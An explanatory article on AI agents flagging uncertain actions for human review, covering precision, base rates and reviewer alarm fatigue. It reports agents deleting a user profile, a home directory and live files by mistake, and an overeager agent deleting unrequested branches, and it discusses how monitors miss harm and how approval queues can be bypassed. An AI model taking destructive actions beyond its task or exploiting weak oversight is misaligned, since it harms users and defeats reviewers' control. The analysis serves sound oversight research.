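# Alarm precision and reviewer fatigue when AI agents escalate uncertain actions to humans

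## How an uncertainty flag brings an agent's action to a human reviewer

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out what the model writes. A coding agent, for example, runs commands and reads, edits, or deletes files on a developer's computer, sometimes for hours. Some of these actions do permanent damage, so developers often make the agent pause until a person approves or rejects its next step. One way to decide when to pause is to measure how unsure the agent is. When an uncertainty signal suggests that the agent's prediction of an action's consequences may be wrong, the system flags the action and sends it to a human reviewer, a step called escalation.

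Most of what an agent does is harmless, so most flags are false alarms. Hospital bedside monitors and the software companies use to detect network intruders have the same problem. People who get many alarms that need no action start answering them slowly, carelessly or not at all, which is known as alarm fatigue. For agents, the practical question is how often flags must be correct for reviewers to catch the harmful actions.

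### One deletion, step by step

In August 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit about asking Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, to back up a system. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent concluded that it had put the backup in the wrong place and tried to delete the misplaced copy. It seems to have been running a Unix-style shell on Windows, where the user's profile folder has an unfamiliar-looking path, and it mistook that folder for the backup. It then deleted the whole profile with `rm -rf`, a command that removes a directory and everything in it without a confirmation prompt.

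The only evidence for this is the user's own post, but reports describe two other agents that were also wrong about what a deletion would remove. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのCodexに不具合、ホームディレクトリを削除する恐れ* (2026) relays OpenAI's explanation of how its coding agent Codex could wipe a home directory. With full access and no sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach), the model tried to redefine the home directory variable as a temporary location and deleted the real directory by mistake. OpenAI describes this as very rare. In TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, another Reddit user's agent was clearing out an old test copy that contained 614 Windows "junctions", folders that point to other locations. The agent followed them into the live files and deleted 48,218 of them.

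In a system with an uncertainty flag, the agent proposes the profile deletion command along with a prediction, stated or implied, that the path holds a temporary backup and nothing of value will be lost. The system computes an uncertainty score for the proposal and compares it with a threshold. *ReDAct* (2026) describes a method that does this at every step, scoring the action after the model has finished its reasoning. If the score is below the threshold, the action runs. If it is above, ReDAct hands the decision to a larger model. Other designs hand it to a person. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) describes a system that sends a request to a human security officer if either the model's uncertainty or a separate risk score passes its limit.

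The deletion command waits while a reviewer checks it. The reviewer needs to see the path, its contents, and the agent's reason for deleting it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues that a flag is only a notification unless it comes with a named person who decides, the evidence behind it, an available verdict, a definition of what pauses, and an event that restarts the work. Deciding what to pause is difficult. If the agent carries on with other steps while the deletion waits, a rejection may arrive after later work has come to depend on it. If everything stops, one doubtful command holds up unrelated work. Approvals can also go out of date, for instance when a folder was empty when the reviewer looked but has files in it by the time the command runs.

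### Where the score comes from, and who sets the threshold

The simplest uncertainty score is the model's stated confidence, which a system gets by asking the model how likely it is that the path is a temporary backup. Other estimators use the probabilities the model assigned to the words it generated, or read its internal representations. Some sample the same decision several times and measure how much the answers disagree. A system can also compare answers from different models. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) evaluates 14 estimators from four families and warns that predicting failure accurately does not by itself make intervention effective.

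A more formal option is a prediction set with a coverage guarantee. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes how KnowNo, a robot planning system, uses one. The language model proposes several candidate next actions and scores each one. Developers set a cutoff beforehand, using example instructions with known correct answers, so that the candidates above it will include the correct action with a probability the user picks, say 90%. The robot acts if only one candidate scores above the cutoff and asks the user if several do. For the backup agent, "delete this folder" and "list its contents first" might both score above the cutoff, and the agent would ask the user to choose. The guarantee holds only if new instructions resemble the examples used to set the cutoff, and it is an average over many instructions, so it doesn't apply to any single deletion. It also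 bounds task failure only if the user chooses correctly when asked, which alarm fatigue makes less certain.

These scores measure doubt rather than danger. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why its coding agent, Claude Code, might take a dangerous action. One is an honest mistake, where the agent misjudges what an action will affect, as in the profile deletion. An uncertainty flag suits this case best. The other three are overeager behavior, instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page, and a model pursuing goals of its own. An overeager agent that deletes remote branches nobody asked it to delete may correctly predict the result. Its low uncertainty score would then be accurate but wouldn't help a reviewer catch the deletion.

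Even an honest mistake goes unflagged if the agent is confident it is right. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight models on decisions such as loan approval and content moderation, and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it chose to escalate. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%).

They also work out where the threshold should sit. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is right. Acting alone costs, on average, (1 − *p*) times the cost of an error. Escalating costs one human review. The agent should therefore escalate whenever

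*p* < 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error).

If a wrong deletion is four times as bad as a review, the agent should ask a human when its confidence is below 75%. If it is fifty times as bad, the threshold rises to 98%. Models' default thresholds vary widely. GPT-5-mini's implicit threshold was about 53%, so it acted even when its prediction was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, while Llama 3.3 70B tended to escalate however accurate it was told its prediction was.

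The formula is correct given its assumptions, but an important one is that the only downside of sending a case to a person is the time they spend on it. This assumes that the reviewer never makes a mistake and does the hundredth review as well as the first.

(These two authors set the threshold on confidence, so raising it produces more escalations. From here on the threshold is on uncertainty, and *lowering* it produces more flags.)

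### The basic rates

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of which would do harm. These numbers are invented to keep the example easy to follow.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The **base rate** is the share of all proposed actions that would be harmful (20 of 1,000, or 2%). **Recall**, or the hit rate, is the share of harmful actions that get flagged (16 of 20, or 80%). The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless actions that get flagged (49 of 980, or 5%). **Precision** is the share of flags that mark a harmful action (16 of 65, or about 25%). In medicine and human factors research, precision is called positive predictive value (PPV).

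The false-positive rate is easily misread because it is a fraction of all harmless actions, most of which the reviewer never sees. In the table, the rate is 5%, but three in four flags are false, not one in twenty. Anthropic's published error rates for its action classifier use the same definitions as the table. Its false-positive rate is the fraction of benign actions the classifier blocks, and its false-negative rate is the fraction of dangerous actions it lets through, or 100% minus recall.

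This assumes someone knows which column an action belongs in. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had language models play three reviewer personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and label the same 125 coding-agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to call. Agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Because the personas were language models, these results suggest that human reviewers would disagree too, but don't measure how much. Many people would disagree about installing an unfamiliar package, though few would about deleting a profile folder. A measured base rate or precision therefore depends partly on who labelled the actions.

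### What a flag is worth once a person answers it

A flag stops nothing on its own. Say the reviewer looks at all 65 flagged actions and rejects 12 of the 16 harmful ones. The **reviewer catch rate**, the share of harmful actions shown to a reviewer that the reviewer rejects, is 75%. Out of the original 20 harmful actions the whole arrangement stopped 12, or 60%. That is the **system catch rate**, and it follows from the other two:

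**system catch rate = recall × reviewer catch rate**

With the counts filled in, 12/20 = 16/20 × 12/16. The 16 cancels, so the equation holds for any agent and any reviewer. The product cannot exceed the smaller of its two factors. A detector with 95% recall and a reviewer who catches 20% of the harmful actions flagged together stop 19% of all harmful actions, while a detector with 50% recall and a reviewer who catches 80% stop 40%.

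The bookkeeping requires that a person answer every flag (if a queue times out and approves by default, that counts as an approval) and that a rejection actually prevent the action. The second condition can fail unnoticed. Jarmak describes auditing a self-designed approval queue and finding scripts that ran anyway when a required component was missing. The system could show a record of approval for actions that had bypassed the reviewer.

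### Blanket prompts, selective flags and late reviews

In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs commands or modifies files. This blanket prompt depends only on the type of action, so it carries no information about the particular case. Deleting a scratch folder and deleting a user profile bring up the same question, and users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

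A blanket prompt has 100% recall for the types of action it covers, and its precision equals the base rate of harmful actions among them. If the agent in the table had to ask about every action, the reviewer would face 1,000 prompts at 2% precision instead of 65 flags at 25%. The system catch rate would then equal the reviewer catch rate, so asking about everything would catch more harmful actions than the selective flag only if the reviewer caught more than 60% of those among the 1,000 prompts.

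Many systems combine selective flags with blanket prompts. The rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) escalates an action if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if it is irreversible, or if it would cost more than the agent may spend alone. The irreversibility condition is a blanket prompt. It would have stopped the profile deletion however sure the agent was, but it would also stop every routine removal of a build folder that has no backup. Evidence about how reviewers respond to one kind of prompt may not apply to the other, because a selective flag indicates that something about the particular action looked odd.

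A person can review an action before it runs or afterwards, and afterwards is often good enough. Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most prompts with an automated classifier, allows edits inside the project folder without a check because version control keeps the old text and a developer can review the change later. After `rm -rf` runs on a profile folder, a reviewer can only record the loss. Jarmak makes the same point about a checkpoint placed after an irreversible deployment. An action can also destroy the means of recovery. In the case TechRadar reported, the deletion took less than two minutes and also destroyed the stored file copies that Git, the version control system, would have needed to restore anything. The system catch rate counts only actions that somebody stopped, so it measures review before an action runs.

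### Lowering the threshold

Suppose the team behind the agent in the table decides that four missed harmful actions are too many, and lowers the threshold. Recall rises to 90%, so the flags now include 18 of the 20 harmful actions. The false-positive rate rises to 15%, so they also include 147 harmless ones. The reviewer gets 165 flags instead of 65, and precision drops to 11%.

If the reviewer still catches 75% of the harmful actions that arrive, the system catch rate rises from 60% to 67.5%, and the change was worth making, leaving aside the extra hundred reviews. If the reviewer catch rate falls to two thirds, the gain disappears. If it falls to 60%, the system stops 54% of harmful actions, fewer than before, and the reviewer does two and a half times the work. A lower threshold helps only if the reviewer catch rate falls by a smaller factor than recall rises. Even a reviewer who never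 tires might catch a smaller share, because the agent was more confident in the newly flagged harmful actions, and they may look more reasonable to a person too.

Turan simulated escalation to a reviewer who is perfect up to a fixed number of reviews and then gets steadily less reliable. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the best policy escalated 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating everything let 57% through. The absolute numbers come from a hard test set and a weak guard, and Turan acknowledges that the shape of the result follows from the assumed fatigue, with no real reviewers involved. How steeply real reviewers decline, and why, are empirical questions. Turan's reviewer becomes less reliable because of the number of reviews, but a person might also stop looking closely because the flags so rarely turn out to matter, even when only a few arrive each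 day.

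## Why rare harm makes most flags false

How often a flag turns out to matter depends on the base rate, recall and the false-positive rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the three. Write *b* for the base rate, *R* for recall and *F* for the false-positive rate. The detector correctly flags a share *b* × *R* of all proposed actions and wrongly flags a share (1 − *b*) × *F*. Precision is the correct share divided by the total:

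**precision = bR ÷ (bR + (1 − b)F)**

The 1,000-action example has a base rate of 2%, which means one action in fifty does harm. Few people would keep using such an agent. Suppose instead that a company's agents propose 100,000 actions a day and 10 of them would do harm, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. The detector has 90% recall, so it flags 9 of the 10. Its precision depends on how many harmless actions it also flags.

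| False-positive rate | True flags a day | False flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |

A detector that lets 99% of harmless actions through sounds accurate, but here it raises 111 false flags for every true one.

The same rule is easier to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

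**odds that a flag is true = (b ÷ (1 − b)) × (R ÷ F)**

Before any flag, the odds that an action is harmful are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, *R* ÷ *F*. With 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the ratio is 90, which raises the odds to about 1 to 111. The flag is strong evidence of harm, but harmful actions are so rare that the flagged action is still almost certainly harmless.

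Recall can do little about this because it cannot exceed 100%. Raising it from 90% to 100% moves precision from 0.89% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-positive rate by a factor of ten moves precision from 0.9% to 8%. For half of all flags to be true, the likelihood ratio has to cancel the starting odds exactly, which gives

*F* = *R* × *b* ÷ (1 − *b*) = 0.9 ÷ 9,999, or about 0.009%.

That is one false flag for every 11,000 harmless actions. The acceptable false-flag rate for any other target precision *P* is this rate multiplied by (1 − *P*) ÷ *P*. A team that needs only one flag in ten to be true could accept nine times as many false ones, a rate of 0.08%.

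The usual way to lower a given detector's false-positive rate is to set a stricter threshold, which also lowers recall. If the stricter threshold cut the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% but halved recall to 45%, precision would still rise from 8% to 31%. The reviewer would see far fewer flags, but more than half the harmful actions would never reach the reviewer.

### Axelsson's intrusion detectors

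*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through this arithmetic for programs that search a network's activity logs for signs of a break-in. The fallacy is ignoring how rare a condition is when interpreting a test for it. If a disease affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

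Axelsson imagined a small network with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. It produces a million log records a day and has perhaps two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, its false-alarm rate would have to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70% and the same false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms would be real.

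Axelsson then relaxed the requirement. If every ten records count as one event, the network has 100,000 events a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 100 false alarms a day. One security officer might get through that many, but at most 2 alarms in 102 would be real. Axelsson thought such low precision would teach the officer to ignore alarms even when there was time to investigate all of them. This was a conjecture based on studies of operators in power stations and other industrial plants. He knew of no experiments with people who respond to intrusion alarms.

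A year later, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) compared the requirement with published tests of real detectors. Several had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, which would put their precision between 15% and 0.15%. The anomaly detectors, which flag whatever is unusual for a user or machine, all missed the requirement by at least a factor of ten. Some of the systems that used learned or supplied patterns of known attacks came close to it, although those in the largest test did much worse on attacks that were new to them. An uncertainty flag is more like an anomaly detector, since an agent is often unsure simply because a situation is unfamiliar.

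The false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 applies to Axelsson's assumed network. Harm is five times as common in the 100,000-action example, so a false-positive rate about five times as high would give the same precision.

### Converting a benchmark's precision

Developers usually test detectors on data in which harmful cases are common. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless actions, the detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 900 harmful actions and 10 harmless ones, a precision of 99%. The same detector had a precision of 0.9% when harmful actions were rare.

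Test sets oversample rare cases because a natural sample may contain too few to measure the detection rate reliably. In Jarmak's example, a workload has 20 defects in every 1,000 items. A natural sample of 100 items would contain 2 defects, and missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Oversampling fixes this, provided somebody reweights the results afterwards.

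The odds form gives the conversion. The likelihood ratio stays the same, so only the starting odds need replacing:

**deployed odds = test odds × (deployed base-rate odds ÷ test base-rate odds)**

Precision equals the resulting odds divided by one plus those odds. On the test set, where half the actions are harmful, the base-rate odds are 1 to 1 and the odds that a flag is true are 90 to 1. In deployment the base-rate odds are 1 to 9,999, so the odds that a flag is true become 90 to 9,999, and precision is 0.9%. The only figures a reader needs from a published result are the precision and the share of harmful actions in the test set, so the conversion works even when the false-positive rate is omitted.

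Researchers who build detectors for AI agents rarely test how precision changes with the attack rate. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of software that looks for compromised or misbehaving agents. In test sets that included both normal and bad cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied the share. They then trained their own detector and calculated that its precision would be 7.6% if 2% of sessions were under attack, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. That result implies a precision of 0.4% at an attack rate of 0.1%.

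The detector had a respectable AUROC, the usual measure, of 0.879. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It stays the same however rare the bad cases are, so it cannot reveal a precision problem. Low base rates can also change which detector is preferable. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports that an ensemble for detecting AI-generated images, which looked better than a single model on the benchmark, would have 13% precision if 1% of images were synthetic, against 57% for the single model, because the ensemble's false-positive rate was nine times as high.

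The conversion assumes that recall and the false-positive rate will be the same in deployment as in the test, but they may differ. Some harmless sessions look much more like attacks than others. When Abbasi and colleagues changed only the proportion of these hard cases among the harmless sessions, precision at a 2% attack rate ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. None of the detectors they trained on one benchmark did better than chance at ranking the sessions in another.

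Small test sets also can't show that a detector's false-positive rate is low enough. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether a monitor can tell from an agent's innocent-looking early steps that it is heading for an unethical act. The benchmark does correct for rarity, and at a base rate of 8% GPT-5.4 had 100% precision while missing 31% of the unethical cases. That precision would stay at 100% at every base rate, which can't be right for a real monitor. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms on about 500 ethical cases, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%. At that rate, precision in the 100,000-action example would be about 1%. To show that a detector meets the 0.009% needed for half its flags to be true, a team would have to run it on more than 33,000 harmless actions without a single false alarm.

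### How well uncertainty scores find agents' failures

Low base rates would matter less if uncertainty scores separated good runs from bad ones very clearly. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested three types of score on five language models doing multi-step tasks with tools: word probabilities, agreement among repeated attempts, and self-assessment. None was reliable across all models and tasks. Agreement among repeated attempts was often the best, but it requires running the task several times, which is awkward when the actions have real effects. Word probabilities did best on the BFCL-v4 benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.71 for three of the five models.

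We can roughly estimate precision from an AUROC and a failure rate if we assume that the scores of failed and successful runs form bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.71, a threshold that flags 10% of successful runs would catch about 31% of failures. If 5% of runs failed, 14% of flags would be correct, and if 1% failed, 3% would be.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. On customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.485 and 0.523 for stated confidence, which is about chance. Word probabilities scored 0.205 and 0.301, which means they ranked cases wrongly more often than rightly. Scores also seem to become more informative towards the end of a run, which is too late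 to stop a deletion in the middle. *Last Step Matters* (2026) cites an earlier study in which confidence at the final step predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.913, against 0.783 for the average over all steps.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, report recall and false-positive rates for a detector that measures how far a run departs from earlier successful ones. It uses the model's internal activations, the text the model produced and any errors from its tools, rather than asking the model how confident it is. They tested it on 165 customer-service runs by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. With the threshold set to flag 10% of successful runs, the detector caught 63% of the failures.

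Its precision on this test set was 98%, but 87% of the runs had failed, so flagging every run would have achieved 87% precision. Naagarajan and Streif recalculated precision for lower failure rates.

| Share of runs that fail | Precision, flagging 10% of good runs | Precision, flagging 5% of good runs |
|---|---|---|
| 87% (the test set) | 98% | 99% |
| 5% | 25% | 38% |
| 1% | 6% | 10% |

They conclude that such a detector should rank runs for human review, not replace it. These figures are also uncertain because the test set contained only 21 successful runs, so a false-positive rate of 10% means the detector flagged about two of them.

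### Errors that do no harm

All these scores predict that the agent will fail or is mistaken, and most mistakes are harmless. An agent that guesses the wrong file name gets an error message and tries again. For an uncertainty flag, precision therefore has two factors:

**precision = P(misprediction, given a flag) × P(harm, given a misprediction and a flag)**

Suppose the agent has mispredicted the consequences of 20% of the actions it flags, and 2% of those mispredictions would do harm. The precision for harm is then 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.4%. Out of 1,000 flagged actions, 200 involve a misprediction, and 4 of those would do harm.

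A better uncertainty score improves only the left-hand factor. Even if every flag marked a real misprediction, precision would be 2%, and 49 of every 50 flags would concern something harmless. Raising precision further requires information about the consequences of a mistake, such as whether the action can be undone. A second screening stage might supply that information before a flag reaches a person.

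The product includes only harm from mispredictions. Harmful actions whose results the agent predicted correctly, like the overeager deletions mentioned earlier, are flagged only by accident, and those flags raise precision slightly.

The 2% is invented, and the true figure probably varies a lot between jobs. Naagarajan and Streif offer a rough comparison. They replayed 596 failed customer-service runs to see whether the agent had taken an action that put the customer's goal out of reach. The agent had done so in 66 runs (11%). In the rest, it had stopped with the job undone, and someone could still have finished it. With the same model, the share was 36% for airline tasks and 2% for retail tasks. Some of the 66 may have been trivial, since an action can put a goal out of reach without doing damage. If 11% of failures were irrecoverable and the detector caught both kinds equally well, its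 precision at a 5% failure rate would be 25% for all failures but only about 3% for irrecoverable ones.

The difference may matter more to some reviewers than to others. A reviewer who sees that the agent was confused in one flag out of five may consider the flags useful, even if only one in 250 prevents any harm. A reviewer whose job is to stop damage may regard the other 249 as false alarms.

### An unknown base rate

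Nobody has a good figure for how often agents' proposed actions would do harm. *PreAct-Bench* takes its 8% from the share of chatbot requests that are malicious, and acknowledges that this is only a stand-in for the rate at which models misbehave. Abbasi and colleagues call the share of hijacked sessions small and unknown, and Axelsson called his own probabilities subjective.

When precision is low, it is nearly proportional to the base rate, so an error in estimating the base rate causes a nearly equal percentage error in estimated precision. With 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, precision is 47% if 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, 8% if 1 in 10,000 is, and 0.9% if 1 in 100,000 is. All three base rates are plausible for some agent. An agent's base rate will also shift when its developers change the model or give it new permissions.

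A team that already has a detector running can measure its precision without knowing the base rate, by investigating a sample of flags and counting how many were right, much as security centers do with their alerts. It can't measure recall from the flags, because the harmful actions that the detector missed are among the unflagged ones. In the 100,000-action example, a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and 90% recall would leave one harmful action a day among roughly 99,000 unflagged ones. Checking a random 1,000 of those every day would find a harmful action about once every three months.

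### Counting flags or incidents

Harmful actions often come in bursts, but the calculations so far count each action separately. An agent that mistakes a live folder for a backup may issue five deletion commands in a row. Suppose the ten harmful actions in the example come from two such incidents, and the detector has the 0.01% false-positive rate that gives 47% precision. The detector then raises 9 true flags and 10 false ones. If each false flag comes from a different task, the reviewer faces 12 situations, 2 of them dangerous, so precision per incident is 17%.

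False flags can cluster too, and then grouping helps. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector's 1,000 false flags might come from only 50 tasks, perhaps because each task uses a tool unfamiliar to the agent. If the 9 true flags come from 9 separate incidents, the reviewer has 59 situations to consider, and precision is 15% per incident compared with 0.9% per flag.

Published rates also depend on the unit counted. A 10% false-positive rate for whole runs, as in Naagarajan and Streif's test, can correspond to a 0.1% rate for single actions. For example, the 100,000 actions could be split into 1,000 runs of 100 actions each, with the ten harmful actions in ten different runs. If false flags occur at random on 0.1% of actions, about 10% of harmless runs will get at least one. The base rate of harm is also higher per run, at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000 per action, so precision per run is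 about 9%, close to the 8% per action. Axelsson recognized this difficulty and avoided it by fixing his unit at ten log records, though he suggested that different kinds of intrusion need different units.

Treating related flags together lets a system wait for more evidence before it acts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives how long a security team should wait after an intrusion signal, given that most users who set one off aren't hackers. Waiting works when an attacker has to take several suspicious steps before causing serious damage. The agent that deleted a whole user profile did it with one command, so the system would have had only one flag as evidence.

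## How people respond to alarms they have learned are often false

A reviewer who has cleared a few hundred false flags will expect the next one to be false too. People who learn that alarms are usually false respond to them more slowly or stop responding. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, a term associated with Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. The effect is only one part of alarm fatigue and doesn't require tiredness, so even a well-rested reviewer who gets five flags a day could show it.

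The human factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people depend on an alarm. They show **compliance** by acting as the alarm recommends when it sounds, and **reliance** by doing nothing while it is silent. He expected false alarms to weaken compliance and missed events to weaken reliance.

When an agent's action is flagged, the reviewer complies by rejecting it and ignores the flag by approving the action without looking at it. Rejecting the action without looking is blind compliance. Checking it first, for example by opening a folder to see what the agent wants to delete, is cross-checking. Reliance means leaving unflagged actions alone, which reviewers have little choice but to do because the system never shows them those actions.

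### Answering some alarms and ignoring others

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) summarizes two early experiments on how precision affects responses. Getty and colleagues (1995) found that people reacted quickly to warnings when 39% or more were true, but slowly at 25%, the lowest precision tested. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) studied whether people responded at all when precision was 25%, 50% or 75%. Most participants answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, which is called probability matching. About one in ten instead answered every alarm at 75% precision or none at 25%.

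When most alarms are false, probability matching (answering alarms at the rate they are true) leads to fewer correct decisions than ignoring them all. Suppose 30% of alarms are true and nobody can tell which. A person who answers 30% of them at random is correct 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the time, while a person who ignores them all is correct 70% of the time. However, matching catches 30% of the real problems, and ignoring every alarm catches none. If a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, answering every alarm can be the best policy even at low precision.

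### Four experiments in a simulated control room

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 students, who played operators in a chemical plant. About six containers of finished product passed a control station every minute. An alarm system showed a green light for containers it classified as good and a red light for those it classified as faulty. Participants had five seconds to send each container for rework or let it pass, and meanwhile they had to order chemicals by doing mental arithmetic. They earned two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one, whether it was a miss or a false alarm.

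The alarm had 80% recall and a 40% false-positive rate in all five groups. The researchers varied only the share of containers that were faulty, from 5% to 81%, so the alarm's precision was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group. All participants practiced on 100 containers with feedback and then saw the alarm's true record, so they knew how often it was wrong.

In the first experiment, the 56 participants had no way to check a red light. By the second half, people in the 10% group answered about 16% of alarms, and those in the 70% and 90% groups answered almost all of them. Almost two thirds of the participants either answered at least 90% of their alarms or ignored at least 90%, although the group averages look something like probability matching. Among the 35 people whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored nearly all of them, 16 answered some, and 3 answered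 nearly all. A team that tracks only its reviewers' average response could miss that some people respond to a share of the flags and others to almost none.

Nobody in this experiment could tell true alarms from false ones, so the 10% group's expected reviewer catch rate is the same 16%. Multiplying that by the detector's 80% recall gives a system catch rate of about 13%. If people answered almost every alarm, the same detector would stop close to 80% of faulty containers.

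In the second experiment, 80 new participants could check an alarm by opening an image of the container, which always showed whether it was faulty. A check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't order chemicals. Participants checked most alarms in every group up to 70% precision. Manzey and colleagues had expected them to check most often at 50%, where they would be least sure, and to ignore most alarms at 10%. But nobody in the 10% or 30% group ignored nearly all the alarms, and only two people in those groups ignored more than half in the second block.

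All this checking made people in the low-precision groups very accurate. The 10% group made the right decision on 98% of alarms. Even if every error was a missed fault, they caught 80% of the faulty containers the alarm flagged. The 70% and 90% groups were right on only 82% and 87% of alarms because they often sent containers for rework without checking. But checking also reduced performance on the other task, where people in the three groups with precision of 50% or less ordered 19% fewer chemicals than their counterparts in the first experiment.

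The third experiment made the check harder by requiring participants to inspect both temperature and pressure, which took about 14 seconds. They checked somewhat less often overall, but the pattern across the groups was much the same. Only three of the 60 participants ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

The fourth experiment used the shorter check again but gave its 60 participants a third task, opening and closing valves to replace coolant. People in the 10% group now ignored most alarms, and 3 of the 12 ignored more than 90%. People in the 70% precision group mostly complied without checking, whereas those at the same precision in the second experiment had mostly checked.

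| Precision | No way to check | Could check | Could check, with an extra task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignored most | Checked most | Ignored most |
| 30% | Ignored nearly all, or answered some | Checked most | Mainly checked |
| 50% | Mainly answered some | Checked most | Mainly checked |
| 70% | Answered nearly all | Mainly checked | Mainly complied blindly |
| 90% | Answered nearly all | Mainly complied blindly | Mainly complied blindly |

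The busy participants in the 10% group still made a higher percentage of correct decisions about alarms than any other group in that experiment. But someone who ignores every alarm at 10% precision is right 90% of the time and catches no real problems, so the percentage of correct decisions is a bad measure of review when harm is rare.

### A reviewer who can check but is busy

A reviewer who can open the folder an agent wants to delete is in much the same position as the participants who could check. If the approval prompt shows only the command, and the reviewer has to leave it and search to find out what is in the folder, they are closer to the people in the first experiment. The results suggest that making the evidence easy to reach can prevent much of the cry-wolf effect, but that having other work to do can bring it back.

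Low precision can create that extra work by itself. If a reviewer gets 1,000 mostly false flags a day and spends a minute on each, checking them all takes almost 17 hours. In the simulation, however, lower precision came with fewer alarms. With so few faulty containers, the 10% group saw only about 42 alarms per 100 containers, compared with about 72 in the 90% group. The experiments therefore don't show what happens when flags are both mostly false and more numerous, as they would be with a lower threshold on an agent's uncertainty.

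The lowest precision tested was also 10%, and several of the estimates for agents are closer to 1%. Participants worked for less than half an hour after training, while a reviewer may do the job for months. Their checks always gave the right answer, whereas a reviewer can inspect a harmful action and still miss the problem, especially when such actions are rare.

Real reviewers should be more careful than the participants, because the simulation penalized misses and false alarms equally, while a reviewer knows that a deleted user profile is worse than an unnecessary check. Even without that incentive, participants were more cautious about misses. Ignoring an alarm at 10% precision carried the same 10% risk of being wrong as complying with one at 90% precision, but in the second experiment participants mostly checked at 10% and mostly complied at 90%. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the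 chemical plant story may have made misses seem more serious, or that people find it easier to forgive a mistake made by following an alarm than one made by ignoring it.

The consequences of doing nothing also differ. A container passed if the participant didn't respond within five seconds, whereas a paused agent usually waits for an answer. A busy reviewer who wants the work to continue therefore has a reason to click "approve".

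When operators can't check whether an alarm is true, Manzey and colleagues would leave less to the operators' judgment. If most alarms are true, they suggest automating the response, since people will comply anyway. If most are false but a miss would be disastrous, they recommend requiring operators to respond to every alarm, as pilots must with the system that warns of midair collisions. For an agent, the equivalent would be blocking every flagged action, which would protect the files but also stop a lot of legitimate work.

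### Blind compliance and cross-checking across studies

In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) pooled data from experiments in which people did one task with an automated aid and another by hand. Blind compliance rose with precision (slope 0.74). If this is an ordinary regression slope, people complied blindly with about 7 percentage points more of the alarms when precision was 10 percentage points higher. They also cross-checked alarms less as precision rose (slope −0.52).

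People seemed to respond more strongly to an aid's misses than to its false alarms. The more often the aid's silence correctly meant that nothing was wrong, the more people relied on that silence (slope 0.89) and the less they cross-checked during it (slope −0.90). The difference between the two cross-checking slopes was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

These slopes are averages over different tasks, and a straight line may fit the checking data poorly. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the rate of checking hardly differed between 10% and 70% precision but dropped at 90%. Schuler notes that few researchers have studied cross-checking, so its slope is presumably based on fewer experiments than the slope for compliance.

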